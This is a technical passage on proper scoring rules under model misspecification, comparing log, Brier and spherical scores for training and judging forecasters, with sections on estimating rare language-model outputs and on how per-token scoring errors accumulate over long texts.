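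The log score has one advantage over the other two scores. Low log regret guarantees low regret under both of them, but the reverse is not true. For example, a report that rules out a 5% event has low Brier regret but infinite log regret. This favours the log score when some users may have very low thresholds. The case for it is weaker when the forecaster knows that no user does.

### When matching the rule pays

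Training on the user's own rule is the best choice in the limit, but the gain can be too small to matter. In *Optimal probabilistic forecasts*, Martin, Loaiza-Maya and colleagues (2020) measured this gain on simulated financial returns. Their learner reports a bell curve for the next return, whose width depends on the latest return. They trained it on several rules, including the log score and two that concentrate on the lowest or highest 10% of returns. The lower-tail rule gives the log score if the return falls in the lowest 10%, and otherwise gives the logarithm of the total probability that the forecast assigned to the rest of the range.

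They compared three situations. In one, the learner's model was correct. In another, the true process had heavier tails and longer-lasting swings in volatility than the model allowed. The last used the same heavy-tailed process but fixed the centre of the learner's bell curve at zero. The average lower-tail scores over 5,000 forecasts were:

| Trained on | Correct model | Wrong model, free centre | Wrong model, fixed centre |
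|---|---|---|---|
| Lower-tail rule | −0.377 | −0.520 | −0.565 |
| Log score | −0.376 | −0.568 | −0.568 |
| Upper-tail rule | −0.380 | −0.957 | −0.564 |

When the model is correct, the training rule hardly matters, as theory predicts. When the model is wrong and its centre is free, training with the user's scoring rule clearly helps. If the centre is fixed instead, the gain almost disappears, and training on the opposite tail does marginally better than training on the matching one. That last difference must be sampling error, since the matched learner cannot do worse with unlimited data.

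Martin and colleagues conclude that a rule rewards what it is designed to reward only if the model is compatible enough with the true process. A bell curve whose centre can move can shift towards the large losses and sacrifice accuracy elsewhere. If its centre is fixed at zero, only its width can change, and because the true process is symmetric, fitting either tail requires about the same width.

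The gain also shrinks as the model gets closer to the truth. When the simulated shocks had nearly normal tails, the lower-tail learner scored −0.524 and the log-trained learner −0.525. Matching therefore helps most when a model is badly wrong but still has parameters that training can adjust to improve the score.

Even a real gain can be hard to detect. In the heavy-tailed case with a free centre, a standard significance test needed more than 1,500 forecasts to show that a tail-trained learner scored better than the log-trained one under the tail rule, but only about 20 to tell the two tail-trained learners apart.

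The specialised forecasts can be very bad for other users. Martin and colleagues also forecast 3,560 daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, using a bell curve whose width follows recent volatility. Training on the lower-tail rule raised the lower-tail score from −0.359 to −0.337. Training on the upper-tail rule raised the upper-tail score only from −0.300 to −0.298 and lowered the log score from −1.57 to −6.44.

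Matching can also slow learning. In *On Misspecification in Prediction Problems and Robustness via Improper Learning*, Marsden, Duchi and Valiant (2021) prove that if the loss is not convex in the learner's parameters, a misspecified learner's worst-case shortfall from the best member of its class generally shrinks no faster than n^(−3/4), where n is the number of observations. They state, without a formal proof, that this covers logistic regression under the Brier score. Under the log score, the shortfall can eventually shrink like 1/n, although this may require a sample exponentially large in the range of the log odds. At these rates, cutting the shortfall to a tenth takes about 22 times as much data under the Brier score and 10 times under the log score. This fits the results of Elliott and colleagues, whose matched learners often did worse than log-trained ones with only 120 observations.

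### Choosing between forecasters

Many users choose between forecasters rather than train a model. Patton's result that all proper rules agree on a ranking requires three conditions: one forecaster must know everything the other knows, as described earlier, the forecasters' models must be correct, and the models must be free of estimation error. If any of these fails, the ranking may depend on the rule.

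One of Patton's simulations imitates daily stock returns, with large losses more common than large gains. One forecaster reports a bell curve with its variance estimated from the past 100 days, and the other reports the distribution of those 100 returns. Patton scores them by the squared error in the reported probability of the return falling below each level, with a weight for each level. The bell curve scores better when the weights are equal, but worse when large losses get much more weight.

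The choice of loss also changed which forecasts ranked higher in real data on US inflation between 1982 and 2016. Patton compared the median forecast of professional economists with that of consumers, using losses that all reward an honest report of the mean. The professionals did slightly better under squared error, but consumers did better under losses that penalised overestimates much more heavily than underestimates.

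Patton therefore advises anyone who commissions forecasts to announce the single loss function they will use to judge them, so that forecasters can fit their models to it. Averaging several measures is a poor substitute, because it can hide that one forecaster is much the best under the measure that matters. Patton adds that in a small sample, a less variable estimate may do better than one fitted to the announced loss, even if its target is slightly different.

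A user who doesn't know which rule to choose can still check whether the choice matters. For yes/no events, every proper rule is a weighted sum of losses at different decision thresholds. If one forecaster has a lower average loss than another at every threshold, it scores better under every proper rule. The Brier-trained learner nearly meets this condition in the safeguards example, so the only reason to use log training there is to serve planners with thresholds between 0.1% and 1.15%.

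### Forecasts for every user at once

Another line of research looks for forecasts that no user will regret having followed. In *U-Calibration* (2023), a forecaster announces a probability in each round and then sees the outcome. The outcomes need not follow any probability distribution. "Regret" has a different meaning here from the one used so far. For a user with loss ℓ, it is the total loss from following the forecasts, minus the total loss from the best fixed forecast in hindsight:

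$$\text{Reg}_\ell=\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(q_t,y_t)-\min_{q^*}\sum_{t=1}^T \ell(q^*,y_t).$$

Under a proper loss, the best fixed forecast is the base rate. The aim is for regret relative to that forecast to grow more slowly than the number of rounds T for every bounded proper loss, so that the average regret per round approaches zero.

Reporting the frequency observed so far does not achieve this. Suppose the outcomes alternate between yes and no, starting with yes, and a user acts whenever the report is above 0.5. After each yes, the report is above 0.5, so the user acts, and the next outcome is no. After each no, the report is exactly 0.5, so the user does not act, and the next outcome is yes. From the second round on, the user is wrong every time, although someone who always acted would be wrong only half the time.

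Adding a little random noise solves the problem. In *Toward Simultaneously Optimal Regret in U-Calibration*, Frongillo, Luo and colleagues (2026) add noise of size proportional to 1/√t to the running frequency in round t. In the alternating sequence, the frequency is never more than about 1/(2t) from 0.5, so the noise soon becomes much larger than that gap and the user acts about half the time, at random. Under squared error, the noise increases the expected loss by its variance, which is of order 1/t in each round and adds up to only about log T.

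Their algorithm has a regret of roughly √T for every bounded proper loss and log T for smooth ones such as the Brier score. Earlier work had reached T^(2/3) for all users through calibrated forecasting. *U-Calibration* improved this to √T, but its algorithms had more regret than necessary for users with smooth losses. If an event never happens, its yes/no algorithm has at least a 12% chance of reporting a probability of 1 in most of the first √T rounds. Over 10,000 rounds, this adds at least 12 units of squared error, while a forecaster who always reported zero would have none.

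These guarantees don't cover the log score, which is unbounded. Their benchmark is also weak. If the ten-safeguards learner reported 27.5% for every question, it would match the base rate and have no regret by this standard, even though 27.5% is far too low for a single safeguard and more than five times too high for all ten.

Omniprediction uses a more demanding benchmark. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes it as requiring forecasts that let a large family of users do at least about as well as they would with any of a set of benchmark decision functions, which can use information about each case. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) gives such a guarantee for all bounded proper losses. The possible shortfall depends on how far the forecaster's reports are from the benchmark's and on a measure of miscalibration that changes little when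 the reports change slightly.

Different scoring rules select different members of a misspecified learner's class, so a forecaster who wants to serve every user may have to make reports that no member of that benchmark class could make. In the safeguards example, no single value of t, the probability that a given safeguard fails, is best under both the log and Brier scores. The true probabilities do at least as well as the log fit under the log score and at least as well as the Brier fit under the Brier score, but they lie outside the class.

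### Recalibration by the receiver

One way to get such reports is to leave the learner alone and correct its output. The receiver records how often the event follows each reported value q, and uses that frequency, r(q), in place of q. The pooling result of Banerjee and colleagues splits the average regret, in the original sense, into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\,d(p,q)=\mathbb E\,d\big(p,r(q)\big)+\mathbb E\,d\big(r(q),q\big).$$

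Recalibration removes the last term, which measures miscalibration. It doesn't change the other term, which arises because different situations get the same report. *Proper Calibeating* (2026) cites several recent analyses of this split for general proper rules.

With enough records, recalibration fully corrects the reports in the safeguards example. The receiver learns to read the log-trained learner's 0.640 and 0.0115 as 0.5 and 0.05, and the Brier-trained learner's 0.501 and 0.0010 as the same two numbers, so the choice of training rule no longer matters. But the records take time to build up. After 100 faults, the estimate of a 5% chance has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points, which is too large for a planner whose threshold is 1%. After 1,000 faults, the standard error is 0.7 points.

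Recalibration does not help the skippers in the harbour example. Both offices' flags are already perfectly calibrated, and no one can tell apart the kinds of morning that share a flag from a record of flags and storms. A logistic regression with two inputs can lose information in the same way. It gives the same report for every point on a given line in the input plane, and the training rule affects the direction of these lines and therefore which situations get the same report.

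The corrected values also depend on the mix of situations behind each report. If one kind of morning becomes more common, a flag it shares with other kinds changes meaning, and the skippers have to relearn it.

### Mixtures outside the class

A learner can also report a distribution outside its class by averaging the reports of several members. In the cellar with two pumps, no single coin can describe pumps that always stop or run together. An equal mixture of a coin that always stops them and one that never does gives the correct distribution, (1/2, 0, 1/2), and raises the expected log score from −1.386 to −0.693. For the ten safeguards, a mixture with 5% weight on t = 1 and 95% on t = 0.474 gives a probability of 0.50 that any one safeguard fails and 0.051 that all ten fail. Failures are dependent under the mixture, although they are independent within each component, because one failure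 makes the t = 1 component more likely and so raises the probability of further failures.

Marsden and colleagues call a learner improper if it may report such mixtures. This sense of "improper" is unrelated to proper scoring rules. They study an algorithm by Vladimir Vovk that weights each member of the class by the exponential of its total score so far and reports the weighted average. Under the log score, with the standard setting, this is Bayesian prediction. For any sequence of data, its total loss exceeds that of the best single member by an amount that grows only with log n. For a learner that must report a member of the class, the excess can grow with √n, at least until n is very large.

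A simpler version was also tested on images of the handwritten digits 3 and 8, mixed with typed digits. It trained ten logistic regressions, each on a random two-thirds of the data, and averaged their reports, weighted by their log scores. Its advantage over a single regression trained on all the data grew with the number of typed digits.

However, the benchmark is still the best single member. Vituri and Feder (2026), in *Misspecified Universal Learning*, use the same standard for the log score. They take the KL divergence of the learner's report from the truth and subtract that of the closest member of the class. They find that the worst case of this difference is about the same whether or not the class contains the truth. Because this standard subtracts the error that comes from the class being wrong, the result shows only that a wrong class adds little further error in the worst case.

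Vovk's algorithm doesn't remove that error either. Marsden and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions, its mixture converges to the best single member as data accumulate. In the pump example, the weights would concentrate on the fair coin, which scores best of any single coin, even though the mixture of the two extreme coins scores far better.

To find that mixture, a learner has to choose the weights that give the combined report the best score. Martin and colleagues did this with three simple models of a simulated time series, refitting the weights to the latest 50 observations. When the shocks were normal or had symmetric heavy tails, training on the log score gave the best results under all six evaluation rules, so training on the evaluation rule itself brought no benefit. When the shocks were skewed, a feature none of the three models had, matching the training rule to the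 evaluation rule helped again for most of the tail rules. On the highest 20% of outcomes, for example, the matched mixture scored −0.347, better than the log-trained mixture's −0.374.

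## Rare disasters and bad data

The case for the log score is strongest when some users act on very small probabilities. Suppose one forecaster reports 0.0001 for a disaster whose true probability is 0.001, and another reports 0.45 for an event whose true probability is 0.5.

| Rule | Regret of 0.0001 when the truth is 0.001 | Regret of 0.45 when the truth is 0.5 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.0014 | 0.0050 | 3.6 |
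| Brier, yes/no form | 0.00000081 | 0.0025 | 3,100 |
| Spherical | 0.00000041 | 0.0035 | 8,700 |

All three rules penalize the second mistake more, but by very different margins. To avoid making it in one situation, a Brier-trained learner will underestimate disasters tenfold in about 3,000 equally common situations, while a log-trained learner will do so in only three.

The Brier score measures absolute error, and 0.0009 is a small number. The log score comes closer to measuring relative error. When p and q are both small, its regret is almost exactly

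$$p\left(\frac qp-1-\log\frac qp\right),$$

which is the true probability times a function of the ratio between report and truth. Holzmann and Klar (2017), in *Focusing on regions of interest in forecast evaluation*, show that this expression is itself the regret of a strictly proper rule, and that adding the same expression for the event's absence gives the log score's regret exactly.

Unfortunately, the formula gives a penalty of 1.4p for a tenfold underestimate and 6.7p for a tenfold overestimate, so the log score penalizes the overestimate nearly five times as heavily. (For errors of equal absolute size, the log score penalizes the underestimate more, as in Machete's drought example.) The Brier score penalizes the tenfold overestimate a hundred times as heavily as the tenfold underestimate.

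Suppose a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of L, so that users take it when the reported probability is above 1/L. If the report is 0.0001 and the truth is 0.001, a user with L just under 10,000 skips the precaution and has an expected loss of almost 10 units instead of 1. For the report of 0.45, the extra loss is at most 0.11. An overestimate can waste at most the 1 unit that the precaution costs. On this scale, underestimating a rare disaster is by far the most dangerous of these errors, and even the log score penalises it too lightly. If each user's two costs sum to one instead, the worst harms from the two reports are 0.0009 and 0.05, and the Brier score's weighting looks more reasonable.

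Reporting zero for an event with probability 0.001 gives infinite regret under the log score but only 0.000001 under the Brier score, barely more than reporting 0.0001 would. Even under the log score, a learner may never incur the penalty in training, because the event has a 37% chance of not occurring in 1,000 observations.

### Selten's objection

Selten (1998), in *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule*, thought this sensitivity was a defect. Under the log score, small differences between small probabilities matter a great deal, and the penalty is infinite if an event that was given zero probability occurs. Selten considered this an unacceptable value judgement.

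Selten wanted a way to compare theories of how people behave in experiments. Suppose subjects choose among three options with probabilities 0.698, 0.300 and 0.002, and pick the last only by accident. One theory predicts (0.7, 0.3, 0) and another predicts one third for each option. The first theory is excellent. Its Brier regret is 0.000008, against 0.24 for the second. But its log regret is infinite, against 0.47 for the second.

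Selten proves that the Brier score is the only rule, up to scale and an added constant, that is strictly proper, treats all outcomes alike, does not change when someone adds an outcome that both theories rule out, and has the same regret when truth and report are swapped. The last property separates it from the log and spherical scores. For example, the log regret is 0.69 if a forecaster reports a coin toss when the event is certain, but infinite if the forecaster reports certainty when the event is a coin toss. The Brier regret is 0.25 in both cases.

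A defender of the log score can answer that the infinite penalty is easy to avoid. If the good theory allows a 1% chance that subjects choose at random, its log regret falls from infinity to 0.0003. Selten's symmetry requirement is also hard to accept for disasters. If the third outcome were a reactor fault instead of a careless choice, the numbers would be the same, but assigning it zero probability would be the forecast's most serious error.

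### Five per cent of the data at 20

The log score's sensitivity to rare outcomes can also do harm. Suppose 95% of observations come from a bell curve centred at 0 and 5% from one centred at 20, both with standard deviation 1. The learner reports a single bell curve of the same width and can adjust only its centre. The best centre is the mean, 1.0, under the log score, but 0 to more than 40 decimal places under the Brier and spherical scores.

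If the values at 20 come from an unplugged sensor, faulty records have moved the log-trained learner's forecast by a full standard deviation. If they are real losses, an insurer who charges the average of the Brier-trained curve charges nothing and loses 1.0 per case. None of the scoring formulas depends on which of these is true, so someone has to find out from the sensor's logs or the insurer's claims.

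The log-trained curve has the right average, but it gives little warning because it assigns a negligible chance to values above 15. The table adds learners that can also adjust the width of their curves, and one that reports a Cauchy curve (a bell shape with much heavier tails) with its scale fixed at 1.

| Learner | Centre | Standard deviation | Chance of a value between −2 and 2 | Chance of a value above 15 |
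|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | – | – | 91% | 5% |
| Log, fixed width | 1.0 | 1 | 84% | below 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Brier or spherical, fixed width | 0.0 | 1 | 95% | below 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Log, free width | 1.0 | 4.47 | 34% | 0.09% |
| Brier, free width | 0.0 | 1.04 | 95% | below 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| Log, Cauchy curve | 0.01 | none | 70% | 2.1% |

When the log-trained learner can adjust the width of its curve, it forecasts ordinary values poorly and still understates the chance of a large one more than fiftyfold. The odd values are also harder to spot, because they lie only 4.2 standard deviations from the centre of its curve, compared with about 19 for the Brier-trained curve. A statistician who wants to find suspicious records might therefore fit with the Brier score first and then check the records that lie far from the fitted centre.

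### Why some fits ignore outliers

At the best fit, the observations pull the centre equally in both directions. For a bell curve of standard deviation 1, an observation at distance r pulls with strength r under the log score. In the family of rules that runs from log (power β near 0) to Brier (β = 1), the pull is proportional to

$$r\,e^{-\beta r^2/2}.$$

Under the Brier score, this is greatest at r = 1 and then shrinks, to about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶ at r = 20. In the example, a power of 0.1 is enough to leave the centre at 0, and a power of 0.01 lowers it from 1.0 to 0.15.

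Basu, Harris and colleagues (1998), in *Robust and efficient estimation by minimising a density power divergence*, proposed the regret of this family as a way to trade efficiency for resistance to bad data. If the data do follow the bell curve, estimating its centre as precisely as the log score does takes 1.3% more observations at a power of 0.1 and 54% more under the Brier score.

Dawid and colleagues give general conditions for a fit to be robust, meaning that no observed value has unlimited influence on it. They measure a value's influence by how far a small contamination at that value shifts the fit, divided by the size of the contamination. For the rules from log to Brier, the influence depends on the slope of the reported density multiplied by the curvature given earlier for this family. The Brier score's curvature is constant, so the influence is bounded whenever the density and its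 slope are. The log score's curvature grows without limit as the reported density approaches zero.

Robustness depends on the model as well as the rule. For the Cauchy curve, the pull under the log score is 2r/(1 + r²), which never exceeds 1 and is only 0.1 at r = 20. In the last row of the table, the centre hardly moves, and large values still get 2.1% of the probability. A learner whose class includes heavy tails can keep the log score without either distorting the centre or understating the risk of disaster, but its forecast of ordinary values is vaguer.

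Dawid and colleagues also simulated how contamination affects confidence regions. They drew samples from a standard bell curve, replaced about 5% of the observations with draws from a curve ten times as wide, and computed regions meant to contain the original curve's centre and width 95% of the time. Regions based on the log score contained both values 65% of the time with 10 observations, 48% with 20 and 36% with 30. Coverage fell with more data because the regions shrank around the wrong values. Regions based on the Brier score, with a correction for its different sampling behaviour, contained both values 94% of the time with 30 observations.

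The simulation is designed to treat the wide draws as errors. If they were genuine data, the standard deviation to be estimated would be 2.4 instead of 1, and the Brier-based regions would assign high confidence to wrong values.

### Scoring only the disasters

Even if disasters matter most, judging forecasters only by how they did when disaster struck is a mistake, because it favors a forecaster who predicts calamity every day. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2017) describes this problem. When people discuss forecasts in public, they tend to start with an extreme event and ask who predicted it. One of the paper's examples is the 2009 L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. An Italian court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter in 2012, and the supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

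In the simulation, each outcome is the sum of a predictable part with variance 1/3 and noise with variance 2/3. An informed forecaster knows the predictable part and reports the correct distribution. An uninformed forecaster always reports the long-run distribution, and an alarmist shifts the informed forecast up by 2.5.

| Forecaster | Log score, all cases | Log score, highest 5% of outcomes only | Censored log score |
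|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | −1.22 | −2.30 | −0.16 |
| Uninformed | −1.42 | −3.03 | −0.20 |
| Alarmist | −5.90 | **−1.88** | −2.21 |

The alarmist scores far worse than the informed forecaster over all cases, but better on the extreme cases alone. If outcomes are predictable enough, the informed forecaster wins on the extreme cases too, so scoring only those cases misleads most when outcomes are hardest to predict.

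The general reason is that multiplying a proper score by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome changes the best report. The expected weighted score is

$$\int w(y)\,p(y)\,S(q,y)\,dy = W\int p_w(y)\,S(q,y)\,dy,\qquad p_w(y)=\frac{w(y)\,p(y)}{W},$$

where W is the average weight. This is the ordinary expected score in a world whose true distribution is p_w, so the forecaster does best by reporting p_w. If an employer multiplies the score by 20 whenever a disaster occurs, a forecaster who believes the chance is 5% should say 51%. If only disasters count, the forecaster should say 100%. The weights on decision thresholds described earlier don't cause this problem, because they don't depend on what happens. Sorting cases by the forecast, as the receiver does in recalibration, is also harmless.

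### Stressing a region without losing properness

The last column of the table uses a proper score that focuses on large outcomes and is built like the tail rules of Martin and colleagues. It is called censored because it ignores exactly where an outcome fell outside the region of interest. Every such outcome gets the same score, the logarithm of the total probability reported for outcomes outside the region.

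Another proper rule rescales the reported distribution to cover only the region and doesn't score outcomes outside it. Holzmann and Klar point out that this rule is insensitive to the probability of the region itself. If the chance of a flood is 5%, a forecaster who puts it at one in a million but describes the sizes of possible floods perfectly scores as well as one who also gets the chance right. They fix this by adding any strictly proper yes/no score for whether the outcome falls in the region. Adding the log score gives the censored rule.

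de Punder, Diks and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, extend censoring to every strictly proper rule. They replace all outcomes outside the region with a single symbol, add up the probability that the forecaster gave them, and apply the original rule to the shorter list. In their example, a vase holds one silver ball, two orange and three blue, and Jim wins a car if he draws silver. Jim believes that the numbers are one, four and one, and his friend Pam believes that they are two, one and three. Pam's log regret is 0.12 and Jim's is 0.32. Once orange and blue become "not silver", Jim's regret is zero and Pam's is 0.07. The Brier score reverses its ranking of the two in the same way.

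A drawback of weighting is that it discards data. Neyman and Pearson proved that when one of two competing forecasts is exactly right, the most powerful test compares their ordinary likelihoods over all the observations, not just the extreme ones. Consistent with this, Lerch and colleagues found that tests based on the plain log score often did as well as tests based on tail-weighted rules, or better, even when the aim was to judge the tail.

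Holzmann and Klar reply that weighted rules are for comparing forecasts that are all wrong. They simulated samples of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution and compared a forecast whose left tail was too heavy with its mirror image. The two forecasts are equally bad overall, and a test based on the log score favoured the first in only 2.5% of samples, the rate expected by chance. A user who cares only about positive values should clearly prefer the first, and a test based on the censored score favoured it in about 60% of samples. De Punder and colleagues prove a matching theorem that the censored likelihood gives the most powerful test when the question concerns only the forecasts for the region of interest.

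These results concern judging forecasts that already exist. Training a limited learner on a region-weighted rule is riskier. Suppose we again fit the fixed-width bell curve to data with 5% of values at 20, using the log score censored below 10. The values near 20 pull the curve upwards, and only the need to leave probability below 10 holds it back. The best centre is 9.6, which makes the learner report a 34% chance of a value above 10, when the true chance is 5%. The rule is proper, so a learner that could report 5% along with the right shape would do so, but this one can't and overstates the risk that the rule was meant to emphasise.

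### Rare outputs of language models

A language model may produce a harmful output so rarely that no test of reasonable size will show it, but produce it regularly once it has answered billions of requests or someone searches for inputs that trigger it. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) therefore tried to estimate the probabilities of such outputs without first observing them.

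They used three small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input. For each combination they chose 256 tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model ranks first with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured these probabilities by running the model on about 4.3 billion inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

They scored the estimates with the Itakura–Saito divergence,

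$$\frac pq-\log\frac pq-1,$$

which depends only on the ratio of truth to estimate. If the truth is 10⁻¹⁰⁰ and the estimate is 10⁻¹⁰, it comes to 206. The squared error is about 10⁻²⁰ and the log regret about 10⁻¹⁰, so the log score would hardly register the mistake either. The divergence also reverses the log score's asymmetry: a tenfold underestimate costs 6.7 and a tenfold overestimate 1.4, whatever the true probability.

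This is the regret of a proper rule, but nobody would want to use that rule to train on outcomes. Up to a constant, it gives a score of −log q if the event does not happen and −log q − 1/q if it does. A forecaster who reports a probability of one in a billion scores 20.7 almost every time and very occasionally scores about minus a billion. Wu and Hilton avoid this problem because they know the true probabilities and can compute the regret directly.

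A scoring rule that is not proper can lead an estimator to understate the risk of a rare failure. Suppose an estimator considers it equally likely that the probability of failure per use is 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹. Under any strictly proper rule, the best report is the average, about 5 × 10⁻⁶. Under squared error in the logarithm of the probability, a popular measure that is not proper, the best report is 10⁻⁷. Over a billion uses, these reports correspond to about 5,000 and 100 expected failures, respectively.

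The divergence is infinite for an estimate of zero, and several methods often returned zero. Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted curve that keeps them above zero. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that fitting this curve requires the true probabilities, which nobody has in a real deployment. They propose a family of proper rules whose weight at threshold c is

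$$(c+\varepsilon)^{-\alpha}.$$

When ε = 0, α = 0 gives squared error and α = 2 gives Itakura–Saito. At α = 1.5, the penalty is the same for overestimating and underestimating by the same factor, and larger values of α penalise underestimates more. A positive ε makes the penalty for an estimate of zero finite.

The size of that penalty still depends on ε, which someone has to choose. At α = 2, the penalty is roughly the true probability divided by ε, so halving ε doubles it. Parulekar and Liu use an ε of 3.3 × 10⁻¹³ at that α, which makes the penalty for reporting zero for a one-in-a-billion event about 3,000.

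In their experiments, which of two methods scores better depends on α. The new method reaches the rare output through a series of less rare steps. The older one, from Wu and Hilton, splits the model's internal activity into two parts and recombines them as if they were independent. It tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest outputs. At α = 1.5 the new method scores better on two of the three models and ties on the other. At α = 2 the older method scores better, because its overestimates avoid the heavy penalty on underestimates.

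The benchmark becomes unreliable for very rare outputs. A one-in-a-billion output appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, so the benchmark's estimate of its probability is uncertain by about half. When Parulekar and Liu removed the noisiest of these estimates, they found that their method's advantage was concentrated among the rarest events.

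## Errors that build up over long sequences

A language model forecasts a text one token at a time. After each prefix it gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and its probability for a whole text of H tokens is the product of these next-token probabilities:

$$q(y_1,\dots,y_H)=\prod_{h=1}^{H} q(y_h\mid y_1,\dots,y_{h-1}).$$

*Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models* (Cen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) factorises the distribution of human text in the same way. A model that got every next-token distribution right would therefore get the probability of every text right.

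The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' conditional probabilities, so the log score of the text is the sum of its token log scores. Brier and spherical scores don't add up this way. Suppose each text is two tokens long and the vocabulary is just a and b. A model gives a probability of 0.5 to a as the first token, and then 0.8 to b as the second. For the text "ab", the token log scores are −0.693 and −0.223, which add up to log 0.4, the log score of the text. The token Brier scores are 0.5 and 0.92, which add up to 1.42. But the Brier score of the whole text also depends on the probabilities the model would have given after an initial b, even though the text starts with a. It is 0.505 if the model would have given even odds there, and 0.38 if it would have given one token a probability of 1.

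If a strictly proper rule scores each token, the sum of those scores is strictly proper for whole texts. Shao and colleagues point out that a model maximises the sum by matching every next-token distribution, and the product of those distributions is the true distribution of texts. Whether the rule is applied to tokens or to whole texts therefore matters only for a model that can't match them all.

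### Scoring letters or whole texts

Suppose half of all texts are "aaa" and half are "bbb", and a learner treats each letter as an independent coin toss that gives "a" with probability t. The learner therefore makes the same report at every position. If the score is a sum over letters, the earlier pooling argument shows that its best t is 0.5 under every strictly proper rule.

If the rule scores whole texts, the expected Brier and spherical scores are highest at different values of t. With s = t(1 − t), the expected Brier score is 1 − 3s − (1 − 2s)³, which is highest at t = 0.82 or 0.18. The expected spherical score is half of (1 − 3s)/(1 − 2s)^(3/2), which is highest at t = 0 or 1, where the coin always lands the same way.

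| Rule | Best t, summed over letters | Best t, whole texts | Chance that the whole-text fit writes "aaa" or "bbb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.5 | 0.5 | 25% |
| Brier | 0.5 | 0.82 or 0.18 | 56% |
| Spherical | 0.5 | 1 or 0 | 100% |

Changing the scoring rule makes no difference here unless the level also changes. The fair coin also gets worse as texts get longer. With 20 letters instead of three, it produces a possible text about once in 500,000 attempts.

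Whole-text Brier scores are hard to compute for real models. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens there are about 10⁹⁰ texts of 20 tokens, and the score requires summing all their squared probabilities. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models*, avoid the sum by drawing two texts from the model. They add one point for each draw that matches the real text and subtract one if the draws match each other. On average this gives exactly the Brier score, but with long texts either kind of match almost never occurs. Their measure, BrierLM, applies the method to runs of one to four tokens and combines the results. Across sizes and training stages of ordinary language models, it had a correlation of −0.966 with the usual log loss, so the two measures ranked those models in nearly the same order.

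### How log training can pick the worse model

Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how the cost of misspecification grows with the length of the text. They measure error by the squared Hellinger distance between the true distribution P and the model's distribution Q,

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_y\big(\sqrt{P(y)}-\sqrt{Q(y)}\big)^2,$$

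which is 0 if the two are identical and 2 if they have no text in common. If someone grades texts on any scale from 0 to 1, the model's average grade is at most D below the average for true texts.

Hellinger distance is not the regret of any proper scoring rule, so training with the log score minimizes a different quantity. In the three-letter example, the fair coin is the worst possible choice by Hellinger distance, with a squared distance from the truth of 1.00, compared with 0.59 for a coin that always lands the same way.

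The approximation ratio C compares what training returns with the best model in the class:

$$D^2(\text{trained},\text{truth})\;\le\; C\cdot\min_{q\,\in\,\text{class}}D^2(q,\text{truth})+\text{a term that vanishes with more data}.$$

If the class contains the truth, the minimum is zero and only the last term remains. For log training, that term is at most 2 log(M/δ)/n, where M is the number of models in the class, n is the number of training texts and δ is the chance that the bound fails. With a million models, 10,000 texts and a 1% chance of failure, the bound is 0.0037. The bound is the same for texts of ten tokens and texts of 10,000, provided the class is no bigger for the longer texts.

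Misspecification removes this protection. The class can contain a model with a squared error of ε² while log training returns one with a squared error of order ε²H. The proof uses a class of two models. In a numerical example, every answer is 100 tokens long. The right answer is a string of a's, except on 0.1% of prompts, where it is a string of b's. Model A picks each token by a fair coin toss on these rare prompts and is perfect on the rest. Model B is perfect except on a different 6.9% of prompts, where it gets the first token wrong a fifth of the time.

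| Measure | Model A | Model B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are wrong | 0.1% | 1.4% | A |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.0020 | 0.0146 | A |
| Log regret, at either level | 0.069 | 0.015 | B |
| Brier regret, summed over tokens | 0.050 | 0.0055 | B |
| Spherical regret, summed over tokens | 0.029 | 0.0021 | B |
| Brier regret, whole answers | 0.0010 | 0.0055 | A |
| Spherical regret, whole answers | 0.0010 | 0.0021 | A |

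Log training selects model B, which is wrong 14 times as often as model A. When model A fails, it incurs a log loss of log 2 at each of the 100 tokens, or 69 in total, but the user gets only one wrong answer. With answers of 1,000 tokens, that loss is ten times as large, and log training still selects model B when the construction makes model B's weak prompts ten times as common. Model B then gets 14% of answers wrong, while model A still gets 0.1% wrong, and the ratio of their squared errors rises from 7 to 73.

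If model A gave the b's zero probability on the rare prompts, its log regret would be infinite, and log training would choose model B however often model B was wrong. Rohatgi and colleagues show that log training can also fail without zeros. For any ε, however small, they can make the b's improbable enough that log training almost surely misses a model with error ε and chooses one whose error is a fixed constant, and more data does not help. If no model in the class understates the probability of any token by more than a factor W, the ratio is at most about H log W, for a given chance of failure.

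### Why another per-token rule doesn't help

In the table, scoring tokens with the Brier or spherical score also selects the wrong model, while scoring whole answers with them selects the right one. So summing over tokens causes this mistake even without the log score's infinite penalty.

Rohatgi and colleagues prove a much more general result for classes in which each position has its own parameters. For any loss a learner applies to each token, even one that uses the true next-token probabilities, there are cases where the learner's ratio is at least of order H.

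The proof uses a guessing game. The right answer to every prompt is the same secret string of H bits, and the prompts are random strings of H bits. For each position, the learner chooses a guess at the whole string. The model then writes the bit that this guess has in that position, unless the prompt equals the guess or the text so far differs from the guess, in which case it writes an error symbol. A model that used the secret string as its guess at every position would fail on only one prompt in 2^H. But the loss at position h depends only on the first h bits, so the learner has to guess the remaining bits without any information about them. Its guesses at different positions disagree, and each distinct guess adds another prompt on which the model fails. The expected error is at least H/8 times that of the best model in the class.

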